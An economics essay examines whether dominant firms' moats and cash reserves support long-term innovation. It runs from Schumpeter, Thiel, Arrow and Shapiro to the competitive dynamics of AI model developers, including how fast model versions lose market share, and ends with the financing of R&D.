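# Competitive moats, cash reserves and the incentive to innovate in dominant technology firms

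## The claim that dominant firms can afford patience and must still innovate

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether large, dominant firms help or hinder technical progress. One well-known argument in favour of dominance is that a firm with a durable advantage earns high profits, which can pay for research that takes many years, while the fear of losing the advantage keeps the firm working on new products. Investors call such an advantage a moat if rivals cannot quickly copy or buy it and it lets the firm keep earning above-normal profits. Economists call the above-normal part rent, which is profit beyond what is needed to keep the firm's capital in its present use.

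The argument claims that a dominant firm has both the ability to innovate, because it has the means, and the incentive, because innovating is more profitable for it than standing still. A firm can have one without the other. A rich company whose customers have nowhere else to go can afford almost any research but may gain little from it, while a startup with a good idea may have a lot to gain but no money.

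A firm's ability to fund long-term innovation can also conflict with its incentive to do so. A moat deep enough to guarantee decades of profit removes most of the threat that would push the firm to innovate, and if that threat remains serious, the profits are not guaranteed. The investor Warren Buffett, who popularised the word "moat", avoids industries prone to rapid and continuous change because a moat that constantly needs rebuilding "will eventually be no moat at all", as Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments* quotes him. His rule is for picking investments, however, and an advantage too short-lived for him might still pay for a good deal of research.

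### Schumpeter and Thiel

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic statement of this claim in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products, methods and forms of organisation keep displacing old ones. He thought competition from new technology mattered much more than price competition among sellers of the same product, because it threatens a firm's existence and not just its margins. This threat, he wrote, "disciplines before it attacks", so even a businessman alone in his field would feel he was competing.

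Schumpeter also argued that dominant firms can be better able to innovate. He compared long-range investment under changing conditions to shooting at an indistinct target that moves jerkily. Firms will attempt it only with some protection, such as patents, secrecy or long contracts. Where those fail, they may need prices high enough to recover the outlay quickly, or spare capacity to fend off rivals. Schumpeter argued that these restrictions allow expansion over decades, much as brakes allow cars to travel faster, although an economist looking at a single moment sees only the restriction. A monopoly, he wrote, often has better financial standing than a crowd of competitors, and a modern firm sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one. He also defended paying for investment out of surplus profits, against theorists who thought borrowing always more rational. He thought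 the main value of being the only seller lay in protection from sudden market disorder and "the space it secures for long-range planning", more than in the chance to charge monopoly prices.

Schumpeter's best example is the Aluminum Company of America, for a long time the single seller of its basic product. Between 1890 and 1929 the price fell to about 12 per cent of its starting level, or 8.8 per cent after adjusting for the general price level, and output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. Patent protection ended in 1909, so the company operated without it for the last two decades of this period. The case shows that a single seller can keep improving for a long time, but not that several competing producers would have done worse. Schumpeter replied that the company's critics simply assumed many small firms would have matched its research. That is a fair objection, but neither he nor the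 critics showed how competing firms would have performed.

Schumpeter defended monopoly less strongly than his admirers sometimes do. He thought lasting monopolies were rare outside public utilities, and that a single seller could keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. A monopoly position, he wrote, was "no cushion to sleep on". He accepted the ordinary case against cartels that bring no better methods, and allowed that a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. He also considered the profit that rewards an innovator "temporary by nature", a phrase from his earlier *Business Cycles* that Sobel and Clemens quote in *Contestable Markets and the Nature of Competition*.

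*Competition Is for Losers*, a 2014 Wall Street Journal essay by the venture capitalist and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, makes a more sweeping version of the claim, and the one best known in Silicon Valley. Thiel compared Google with the American airlines. In 2012 the airlines took in $160 billion and made 37 cents per passenger trip, on an average one-way fare of $178, while Google took in $50 billion and kept 21 per cent of it as profit. He argued that a firm in perfect competition is too focused on today's margins to plan for a distant future, while monopolists can "finance the ambitious research projects that firms locked in competition can't dream of". By a monopoly he meant a company so good at what it does that no other firm offers a close substitute, and he excluded firms that win by breaking the law or through government favour. He conceded that in a world without change a monopolist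 only collects rent.

Thom Lambert (2014), in *Peter Thiel on the Virtues of Monopoly*, welcomed Thiel's essay as a corrective to his own field, antitrust law. He compared it with a passage by US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", draws people into the risks that produce innovation. Scalia's point is about the prospect of a monopoly. Thiel makes that point too, but he also claims that firms that already have a monopoly use its profits to keep innovating. His history supports the first claim much better, because in each case the next advance he names came from another company. IBM's dominance in hardware gave way to Microsoft's in software, and Apple's phones then cut into Microsoft's.

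Thiel's main example of a monopolist that keeps innovating is Google. An MIT Technology Review piece on his book lists fields that search profits allowed Google to enter, including cloud computing, mobile devices and robotics. Yet by Thiel's own figures, search advertising still brought in 95 per cent of Google's revenue. He also writes that Google does not have to worry about competing with anyone. If that is true, Google lacks the fear of competition that Schumpeter expected to drive innovation.

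Thiel's contrast between monopoly and competition is also incomplete. *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition*, a Mises Wire commentary on the essay, points out that by "competition" he means the textbook model of perfect competition, in which tiny identical firms earn no economic profit. A market with a few large, cash-rich firms selling different products fits neither that model nor his picture of monopoly.

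### Cash, and the difference between two profits

A dominant firm's ability to wait for returns depends more on its cash than on its reported earnings. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for AI are mostly data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a firm's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Profit and free cash flow can differ because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, while the company has to pay the builder much sooner. A company can therefore report a healthy profit but have negative free cash flow, which it must cover by drawing on reserves, borrowing or selling shares.

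A firm without profits can also pay for long research by selling shares, which weakens the claim that dominant firms are better able to be patient. Carl Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thought Schumpeter's point about finance had "much less salience" in an age of developed capital markets and venture capital.

Richard Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of the theory and evidence, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Suppose a new product costs $2 billion to develop. Before that cost, an established firm would earn $10 billion with the product and $9 billion without it. Its incentive is $1 billion, so the project is not worth doing, however much cash the firm holds. A newcomer would earn $4 billion with the product, also before that cost, and nothing without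 it. Its incentive is $4 billion, so the project is worth doing if somebody will fund it.

Now suppose a rival is about to launch the same product, so that the established firm would earn only $3 billion if it did not innovate. If it could still earn $10 billion by innovating, its incentive to innovate rises to $7 billion, though it is no richer than before. Shapiro stresses that the profit without innovation is usually not today's profit, because other firms may innovate in the meantime.

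The main objection to Schumpeter is Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist safe from competition has less reason to invent than a competitive firm, because the invention partly replaces profit the monopolist already earns.

### Shapiro's three principles

Textbooks often present Arrow and Schumpeter as opponents. Shapiro, an economist at Berkeley who has also worked in antitrust enforcement, argues that they are compatible, and a little algebra shows why. Let X₀ be the number of units a firm would sell without innovating and M₀ its profit margin on each. Let ΔX and ΔM be the extra units and the extra margin that innovation brings. The gain in operating profit is then

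ΔΠ = X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

The term X₀ΔM is the extra margin on units the firm would have sold anyway. It grows with the size of the firm, which favours Schumpeter, because a company that answers a billion queries a day gains more from cutting the cost of each answer than one that answers a million. The term M₀ΔX is the profit, at the old margin, on extra sales. This term favours Arrow, because a firm that already serves most of the market has few sales left to win. The last term is the extra margin on the extra sales.

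The evidence Gilbert surveyed tends to support this. He found modest evidence that process innovations, meaning cheaper ways of making the same thing, are more profitable for large businesses. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly or high concentration promotes innovation, and some evidence that competition does.

Shapiro condenses the theory into three principles:

- **Contestability** is the degree to which profitable sales move to whoever offers customers more. Strong brand loyalty or high switching costs reduce it, and the incentive to innovate falls with it.
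- **Appropriability** is the degree to which an innovator, and not its imitators, captures the value of the innovation. If rivals can copy quickly, even a successful innovator earns little.
- **Synergies** come from combining complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as computing capacity, customers and distribution. They bear on ability, whereas contestability and appropriability bear on incentive.

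Arrow warned about firms whose present sales are safe whether or not they innovate, and Schumpeter about innovators that cannot keep their reward. A market can avoid both problems if customers are free to leave and a successful innovator keeps its gains for a while. None of the three principles involves market concentration, and Shapiro considers static measures of it a poor guide to innovation, since fierce competition may itself leave a successful innovator with most of the market.

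Shapiro also traces part of the disagreement to loose use of the word "competition". In many growth models, "more competition" means faster imitation, so it discourages innovation. Competition can also mean rivalry to serve customers better, and he reads the evidence as strongly supporting the view that this kind encourages innovation.

Shapiro calls his thesis a hypothesis and built it for judging mergers, where it gives definite answers. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission declined to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms developing enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission's chairman cited the lack of any general causal relationship between innovation and competition. Shapiro would have presumed harm because the merger removed the only rival, unless the companies could show offsetting gains in appropriability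 or synergies. He does not claim that his principles predict how much a given firm will spend on research or how patient it will be.

Ketan Ahuja (2026), in *Innovation Ecosystems in Antitrust*, argues that courts focus on firms' incentive to innovate and neglect their ability to do so, which matters just as much. In his account, ability depends on much more than cash, including shared knowledge, access to other firms' products and technologies, and employees who take their know-how to new jobs. If he is right, a moat that closes off those channels can fund one firm's research while making everyone else's harder.

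Ahuja also shows that the usual evidence about incentives to innovate can be weak. In 2022 a US court rejected the government's claim that a merger between UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare would reduce innovation, partly because rival insurers testified that they would compete as hard as ever. Ahuja suggests that no executive would publicly say otherwise.

### The companies that build AI models

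A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Four of the companies spending heavily on AI can draw on other profitable businesses. Google mainly sells advertising, mostly alongside search results, and also sells cloud computing. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft sells business software, the Windows operating system and cloud computing, and Amazon combines online retail with a large cloud business. These four come closest to the firm Thiel had in mind, though most of their moats are in markets older than AI.

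OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell subscriptions to their assistants and charge businesses to use their models. Both have depended on investors to fund model training, so their ability to wait depends on their investors' patience as well as their own sales. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and the retail and cloud company Alibaba, mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They sell access to models they host, and Alibaba also sells the cloud computing that customers use to run them. An open release gives up some of the developer's ability to profit from its innovation, since other companies can host the same model and charge for it.

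## What protects an AI developer's lead, and how fast the protection wears off

An AI developer can protect its lead by keeping rivals from imitating it (appropriability) or by having complementary assets that rivals lack. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use this distinction, which comes from the economist David Teece, to forecast the AI industry in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expected appropriability to offer little protection, because neither intellectual property nor secrecy would keep capable entrants out for long. They expected complementary assets to protect the leaders much better.

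They discuss six such assets: computing capacity, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user-generated data that can help improve the model. Early success can bring a developer more of each. In 2024, they therefore predicted an oligopoly in which a few companies own the general-purpose models and newcomers build applications on top, much as smartphone app makers do. They point out that competitors also understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop, but Google and Amazon kept their customers through better execution, constant improvement and network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people use it.

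Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope of avoiding this outcome was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to help its other businesses or attract scarce researchers. They had Meta in mind, but had doubts about whether it would keep giving its models away. In April 2026 Meta introduced its Muse Spark model without downloadable parameters (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, latest version). Most of the pressure from open-weight models now comes from Chinese companies.

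### Computing capacity

The cost of computing capacity could keep rivals out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses estimates of roughly $100 million to $1 billion for a frontier training run, and a successful model then needs many more chips to answer its users. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests that scarce capacity may also limit how much of the market any one provider, including the leader, can capture.

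Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching today's best model will take a sixth of the computation in one year and a thirty-sixth in two. But the leader can use the better algorithms too. If two developers know the same methods and one has six times the computing capacity, the smaller one stays about a year behind, and if the advantage is only twofold, the gap is less than five months.

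In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The final training run may therefore be a lower barrier than outsiders assumed. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing as on the final training runs of the models they released. Developers use much of their computing capacity to find better methods, so its value as a moat depends partly on how long they can keep those methods to themselves.

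### Data, distribution and switching costs

A company with many users can see which answers they accept and train its next model on that data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in an AI newsletter, suggests that closed developers could use such feedback to pull ahead of open-weight ones. Open-weight developers receive much less of it when their models run mainly on other companies' servers. But closed developers also miss some feedback when other companies build products on their models, and those companies learn a good deal about what their own customers want and how the models fail them.

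Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have an advantage in distribution because they can put an assistant inside products that people already use. Many users keep the default option, which is why Google paid to make its search engine the default, a practice that led to antitrust litigation. Yet ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, even though OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine of its own. ChatGPT now has the advantage of being the assistant many people tried first.

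Switching AI models is hard for business customers mostly because they lose what they have learned about the old one: which instructions work, where it fails and how to test it. In a two-period economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A customer adapts the developer's AI model to its own product and gets better at doing so, and in the second period a rival offers an alternative. Publishing more information helps the customer adapt the developer's AI model, but it also makes it easier to start using the rival's.

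If customers learn little that is specific to the developer's model, the developer does best to publish everything, charge a high fee and let them leave later. If they learn more, it does better to publish less and make leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee at first, because customers who use the model heavily will find it hard to leave. This protection weakens if customers can apply what they have learned to the rival's model. The theoretical model explains how lock-in could arise, but does not measure how strong it is.

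Data from OpenRouter suggest that the protection for an AI developer's lead can be quite weak. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Buyers can switch models by editing one piece of text. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment to a change in the models on offer. They still have to test a new model on their own work, and small buyers may never find that worthwhile.

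### Secret methods, talent and brand

Secrecy protects a method only until someone else discovers or learns it. A rival can also get some of the benefit without learning the method, through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, but both companies sell access widely and cannot easily tell customers who are distilling their models from ordinary heavy users.

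In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web). It is unclear how much this has helped them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

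Talented researchers protect a developer's lead only while they stay. A researcher who moves to a competitor brings knowledge of what worked and, perhaps as usefully, what did not. Such moves help the rest of the industry at the leading developer's expense.

Brand is harder to judge because it is easily confused with quality. In spring 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 72.9 per cent on a coding benchmark, against Claude's 60.4, but Claude was still the most used model in both of the coding applications that Fradkin examined. Fradkin could not tell whether buyers trusted the name, whether Claude worked better with their tools, or whether it was better in ways the benchmark didn't measure. If Claude was better, a rival could win those buyers by improving its model,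 but it would take longer to match a trusted name.

### The "no moat" memo and the oligopoly forecast

In May 2023 an internal Google memo leaked under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". It argued that the large companies would lose out to nimbler open-source developers, largely because improving and adapting open models was becoming cheap.

Open models did catch up with particular closed ones, slowly at first and then faster. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the memo, later compared scores across several benchmarks, setting the best result of each period to 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until July 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek roughly matched it that December.

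Open models have remained some months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. The private-test figure may be the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. By early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

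A lead of a few months is still worth a great deal to some buyers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, and was back at 25 per cent by December. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about 66 per cent of usage there, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu's (2026) study of concentration in the AI supply chain.

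Revenue is much more concentrated than usage. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

| Market | Basis of the shares | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
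| AI models | Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| AI models | Paid revenue on OpenRouter, early 2026 | about 3,500 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cloud infrastructure | Market share, 2025 | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Market share, 2025 | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share, 2025 | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | One supplier, ASML | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |

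The model market is about as concentrated as one with nine equal competitors when measured by usage, but one with about three when measured by revenue. The two figures are from dates a few months apart, but the main reason for the gap is probably that cheap models process many tokens and bring in little revenue from each. Akimitsu concludes from the usage figure that models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Revenue is the better measure for judging who can earn rents, and by that measure the oligopoly forecast has done well so far. Demirer and colleagues also find that the number of developers of closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of developers of open models reached 75.

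The memo was right that the leaders could not prevent imitation, but its prediction that they would lose out because of it has not come true so far. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because, by the time an open model can do a task and make it cheap, the best closed models can do something more valuable.

The extreme concentration among chip suppliers makes it harder for a newcomer without a supply contract to enter the market. But it also leaves established developers dependent on the same few suppliers, and some of them also rent computing power from rivals.

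### How fast a model version loses its market

Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how quickly a trained model loses its value. They treat each version, meaning one fixed set of parameters sold under one name, as a separate asset. A version does not wear out, since a model trained in 2024 answers a question as well today as it did then, so if it earns less, that is because customers now have something better.

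They rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly record from 437 saved copies of its web pages and from its own recent data. The record covers 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, and measured its capability using benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth of available versions when it appeared, and followed 62 of these for at least 26 weeks, counting from four weeks after launch to give buyers time to adopt the version.

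Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks and 96 per cent after a year. How fast a version loses share depends on what it is used for. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic OpenRouter classifies, a version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months, and in translation the share does not decline.

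These figures are shares of a market that was growing fast. Over a typical frontier version's first year, revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold, so a version could lose over nine tenths of its share and still earn about as much as before. Among the frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8 per cent lower. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the same loss of share would have cut a typical version's revenue by 67 to 78 per cent.

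Developers rarely cut the price of an ageing version, even as it loses customers. The prices of closed models changed in only 1.8 per cent of the weekly observations that Demirer and colleagues collected, against 5.5 per cent for open ones. The price of a given level of capability falls because new versions offer more for the same money. The cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much two years later.

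### Who takes the lost share

Zhang and colleagues estimate that about four fifths of the share a frontier version loses in its first year goes to newer versions from other developers. They assume that a version's appeal to buyers stays constant once it is at least 26 weeks old, provided its price hasn't changed. If the combined share of these old versions falls, they infer that the alternatives have improved and attribute the loss to the versions that gained share.

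The estimate is fairly stable for age limits between 12 and 45 weeks, but drops to 53 per cent at 52 weeks, when few versions are old enough to use for comparison. The developer's own newer versions take between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily its customers move to its next model.

The study of individual releases gives weaker support. An incumbent's loss over eight weeks was unrelated to how capable the new rival was or how much share that rival gained. The study attributes this to overlapping releases. Each of the four flagship versions examined in detail faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so there is hardly ever a quiet month for comparison.

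Other research on the same marketplace seems to contradict the four-fifths figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found that usage of its predecessor collapsed, but usage of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not obviously change. Usage of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly with no visible loss to other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented later work, concludes that demand for new models rarely comes from other developers' users.

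The two findings are largely compatible, because Fradkin measured the amount of usage in the weeks around a release, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares over a year. In a fast-growing market, a new model can take most of the growth while the old one's usage stays level, which reduces the old one's share without taking its existing business. Some of this happens within individual customers. Zhang and colleagues followed 277 applications and found that old versions lost share within them as each application shifted work to newer models. Missing the growth reduces a developer's profits less than losing present sales does, at least until the growth stops.

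### A formula for the rate of loss

The authors also derive the speed of decline from a standard model of demand, in which buyers choose among versions by capability and price, with some variation in taste. If prices stay the same and all the alternatives improve at the same pace, a fixed version's share falls each year at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

Here θ is how sensitive demand is to capability, s is the version's own share of the market, and g is the yearly growth in the alternatives' capability. Each improvement in the alternatives makes them more attractive in proportion to θ, and they make up the other 1 − s of the market.

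Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share about fifteenfold. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had a 1.6 per cent share. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e⁻ˣ of the original, so this version would lose 94 per cent of its share in a year. The separate accounting of who gained what, which uses neither θ nor g, attributes 2.56 log points to the alternatives, or 92 per cent.

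The formula also predicts which uses should have faster declines. Across twelve categories, the measured rates averaged 0.96 times the predicted rates, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.77 to 1.10. The clear exception is translation, where the formula predicts a decline but the data show none.

The formula implies that a developer with 27 per cent of the market, roughly the average of the three largest, would lose 87 per cent of its share within a year if it stopped all releases. If every closed developer stopped at once, each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share a year to alternatives outside the group, which the paper's model treats as open-weight.

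### What a developer carries into its next model

A developer's position lasts much longer than any single version of its models. Training a model leaves the developer with data, methods, software and a base for training the next one. To measure how long this advantage lasts, Zhang and colleagues studied 47 occasions when a developer's own release raised its standing against the five leading developers by at least 0.15 standard deviations. The average lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

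Such leads shrink by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 per cent, according to the paper. A lead halves in about 12 to 17 months, whereas a single version's revenue share halves in about three months. These estimates are rough. For the releases just described, the fitted rate was 0.74 log points a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.17 to 1.42 (16 to 76 per cent a year). The extra revenue that came with a lead showed no measurable decline within a year, although that estimate is also imprecise.

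A company whose products quickly go out of date can keep its lead by replacing them itself, as Anthropic did on OpenRouter. Anthropic had the highest revenue there in 106 of 116 weeks. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over 80 per cent of paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when its successor and several rival models came out.

By one calculation, at least three quarters of what developers spend on new versions in a year only replaces what competitors have made obsolete. With a gross margin of 60 per cent, a version that cost $500 million to develop would need to be earning revenue of about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year within roughly a month of launch to pay for itself. Few versions could do that alone, but a developer can make several from the same base and reuse much of the work in later ones. No developer discloses how much it spends on short-lived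 versions and how much on longer-lived capability, so outsiders can't tell how much lasting value the money buys.

Buffett avoids companies whose moats need this much rebuilding, but a lead that halves in a little over a year lasts long enough for a developer to finance its next model if revenue keeps growing. It offers much less security for research that will take ten years.

### Customers who switch less easily

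OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, so declines there are probably faster than in much of the business market. Companies with negotiated contracts and carefully tested systems switch more slowly. Their purchases don't go through OpenRouter, and neither does the use of consumer products such as ChatGPT.

Demirer and colleagues found that, among businesses buying models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these companies still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, which suggests that they were trying out others without dividing much of their work. By contrast, all four OpenRouter applications that Fradkin studied made substantial use of several models, a practice economists call multihoming.

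The Azure figures show that having many models available does not by itself make customers spread their business across them. The figures do not measure how loyal companies are to a developer, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on the service at the time, so a company that changed model usually stayed with OpenAI. A company could also buy Claude or Gemini elsewhere without appearing in the data as a user of several models.

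Consumers often do not choose a model version. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, most users switch to the new one automatically. The old version may then lose traffic faster than it would on OpenRouter, but OpenAI keeps the customers. If a company has a popular assistant, the rapid ageing of its models mainly means that it must keep paying to develop new ones. Its revenue is threatened only if it falls far enough behind for people to notice.

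### Why the race may involve too little investment

Zhang and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, developers invest less than would be best for society, even if much of their spending only replaces what competitors have made obsolete.

When a developer improves its model, part of its reward is profit taken from rivals, which benefits nobody else. Economists call this business stealing, and it encourages too much investment. But buyers also gain, because they would have paid more for the better model than it costs them. The developer receives none of that benefit, so it has too little reason to invest. The authors compare the two effects by the ratio

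(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is one developer's market share and s₀ is the share of the outside option, made up of free services and small or unidentified models. With three developers at 27 per cent each and 19 per cent outside, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.73, or 0.74. Business stealing is thus about three quarters as large as the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it.

The ratio is below one whenever any customers choose the outside option, because the model assumes that suppliers of that option charge only their costs and so have no profit to lose. The finding of too little investment therefore follows from the assumptions about demand and pricing, and the data determine only the size of the shortfall. The model also assumes that each developer sets the most profitable price at launch, taking its rivals' prices as given. The main estimate of how buyers respond to price does not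 fit this assumption well, because it implies that developers could earn more by charging more. Other estimates and a range of profit margins give ratios between 0.15 and 0.89.

The calculation includes developers' profits, the gains of the businesses that buy from them and the cost of computing. It excludes accidents, misuse and any other harm to third parties, so it cannot show whether faster progress would be good for society.

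It also holds the rivals' investment fixed. To test whether this matters, a simulation had two developers each decide every month whether to release a new version. If a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year. A planner who also counted the buyers' gains would choose six to twelve releases a year, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. For release costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the simulation has no stable outcome of this kind because each developer keeps changing its plan in response to the other. At every release cost tested, a cartel that maximised the two developers' joint profit would release less often than the planner. At 0.6 per cent, it would release three times a year, compared with four for the competing developers.

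## How profits and cash reserves pay for long research

A long research programme needs funding for years after a developer's present lead has faded. Finance theory usually starts from a theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, which implies that in ideal capital markets a firm can fund a good project equally well from profits, loans or new shares. A cash reserve would then not make a firm more patient, because investors would fund any good project whenever it needed money. If reserves do make firms more patient, it is because real investors are harder to persuade, especially about research.

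### Why research is hard to finance from outside

Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, survey the obstacles to financing research and development (R&D). One obstacle is that the results are very uncertain, especially at the start. A few projects earn enormous profits, and some evidence suggests that the distribution of profits is so skewed that it has no finite variance. If so, standard methods of adjusting for risk work badly.

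Investors also know less about a project than its researchers do. Suppose each of many projects costs $100 million, and half would return $150 million and the other half $30 million. The average return is $90 million, so an investor who cannot tell the projects apart will fund none of them, although half are worth funding. In milder cases, investors provide money but demand a higher return from everyone. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 model of a market where buyers cannot judge quality.

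A firm could win investors over by explaining its idea in detail, but its competitors might then learn the idea too. Surveys of manufacturers found that copying an invention could cost as much as 50 to 75 per cent of what the original cost. That is still cheap enough to make firms guarded about their plans, which leaves investors with less information.

Taxes make new shares more expensive still. Let r be the risk-adjusted return investors require, τ the corporate tax rate, θ the tax rate on dividends and c the tax rate on capital gains. Hall and Lerner give the return a project must earn under each kind of funding. The last column assumes that r is 10 per cent, τ is 21 per cent, and θ and c are both 20 per cent.

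| Source of money | Required return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | r(1 − τ) | 7.9% |
| Profits kept in the firm | r(1 − θ)/(1 − c) | 10.0% |
| New shares | r/(1 − c) | 12.5% |

Debt is the cheapest source in this example, but it suits research poorly. A bank prefers to lend against assets it could sell if the borrower failed, and half-finished research is worth little to anyone else. Interest payments also require a steady income, which research may not bring in for years. According to Hall and Lerner, there is solid evidence that firms avoid using debt to fund R&D. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that credit market development had no effect on R&D, but better access to share issues did.

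*Financing Innovation*, a literature review by Kerr and Nanda (2014), reports that more recent work gives debt a larger role. For AI companies, the type of spending probably matters a good deal, because lenders can take data centres and chips as security, but not researchers' knowledge.

### What an interruption costs

Wages for scientists and engineers make up half or more of R&D spending. Much of what these people learn is never written down, so a firm that dismisses them loses some of the knowledge it paid for. If it restarts the programme later, it has to hire new people and wait while they learn the work. Firms therefore try to keep their R&D spending steady even when their income varies.

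A simple calculation shows how much steady funding can be worth. Imagine a programme that costs 1 a year for ten years and pays off only if the firm completes it. The firm pays each year's cost at the start of the year, and the programme then survives that year's funding decision with probability q. Leaving out interest, the chance of finishing is q¹⁰ and the expected spending is

1 + q + q² + … + q⁹ = (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q)

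To break even, the programme needs a payoff equal to its expected spending divided by its chance of finishing:

V = (1 − q¹⁰) / ((1 − q)q¹⁰)

If q is 0.90, the firm finishes only 35 per cent of the time and needs a payoff of about 18.7, nearly twice the programme's full cost. If q is 0.98, it finishes 82 per cent of the time and needs about 11.2. Replacing the 10 in the formula with another number of years gives the results for shorter and longer programmes.

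| Length | Chance of finishing, q = 0.90 | Break-even payoff, q = 0.90 | Chance of finishing, q = 0.98 | Break-even payoff, q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 6.9 | 90% | 5.3 |
| 10 years | 35% | 18.7 | 82% | 11.2 |
| 20 years | 12% | 72.3 | 67% | 24.9 |

Unreliable funding hurts long programmes much more than short ones. If funding has a 90% chance of continuing each year and only completed programmes earn a return, a five-year programme must return about 1.4 times its full cost to break even on average, and a twenty-year programme about 3.6 times.

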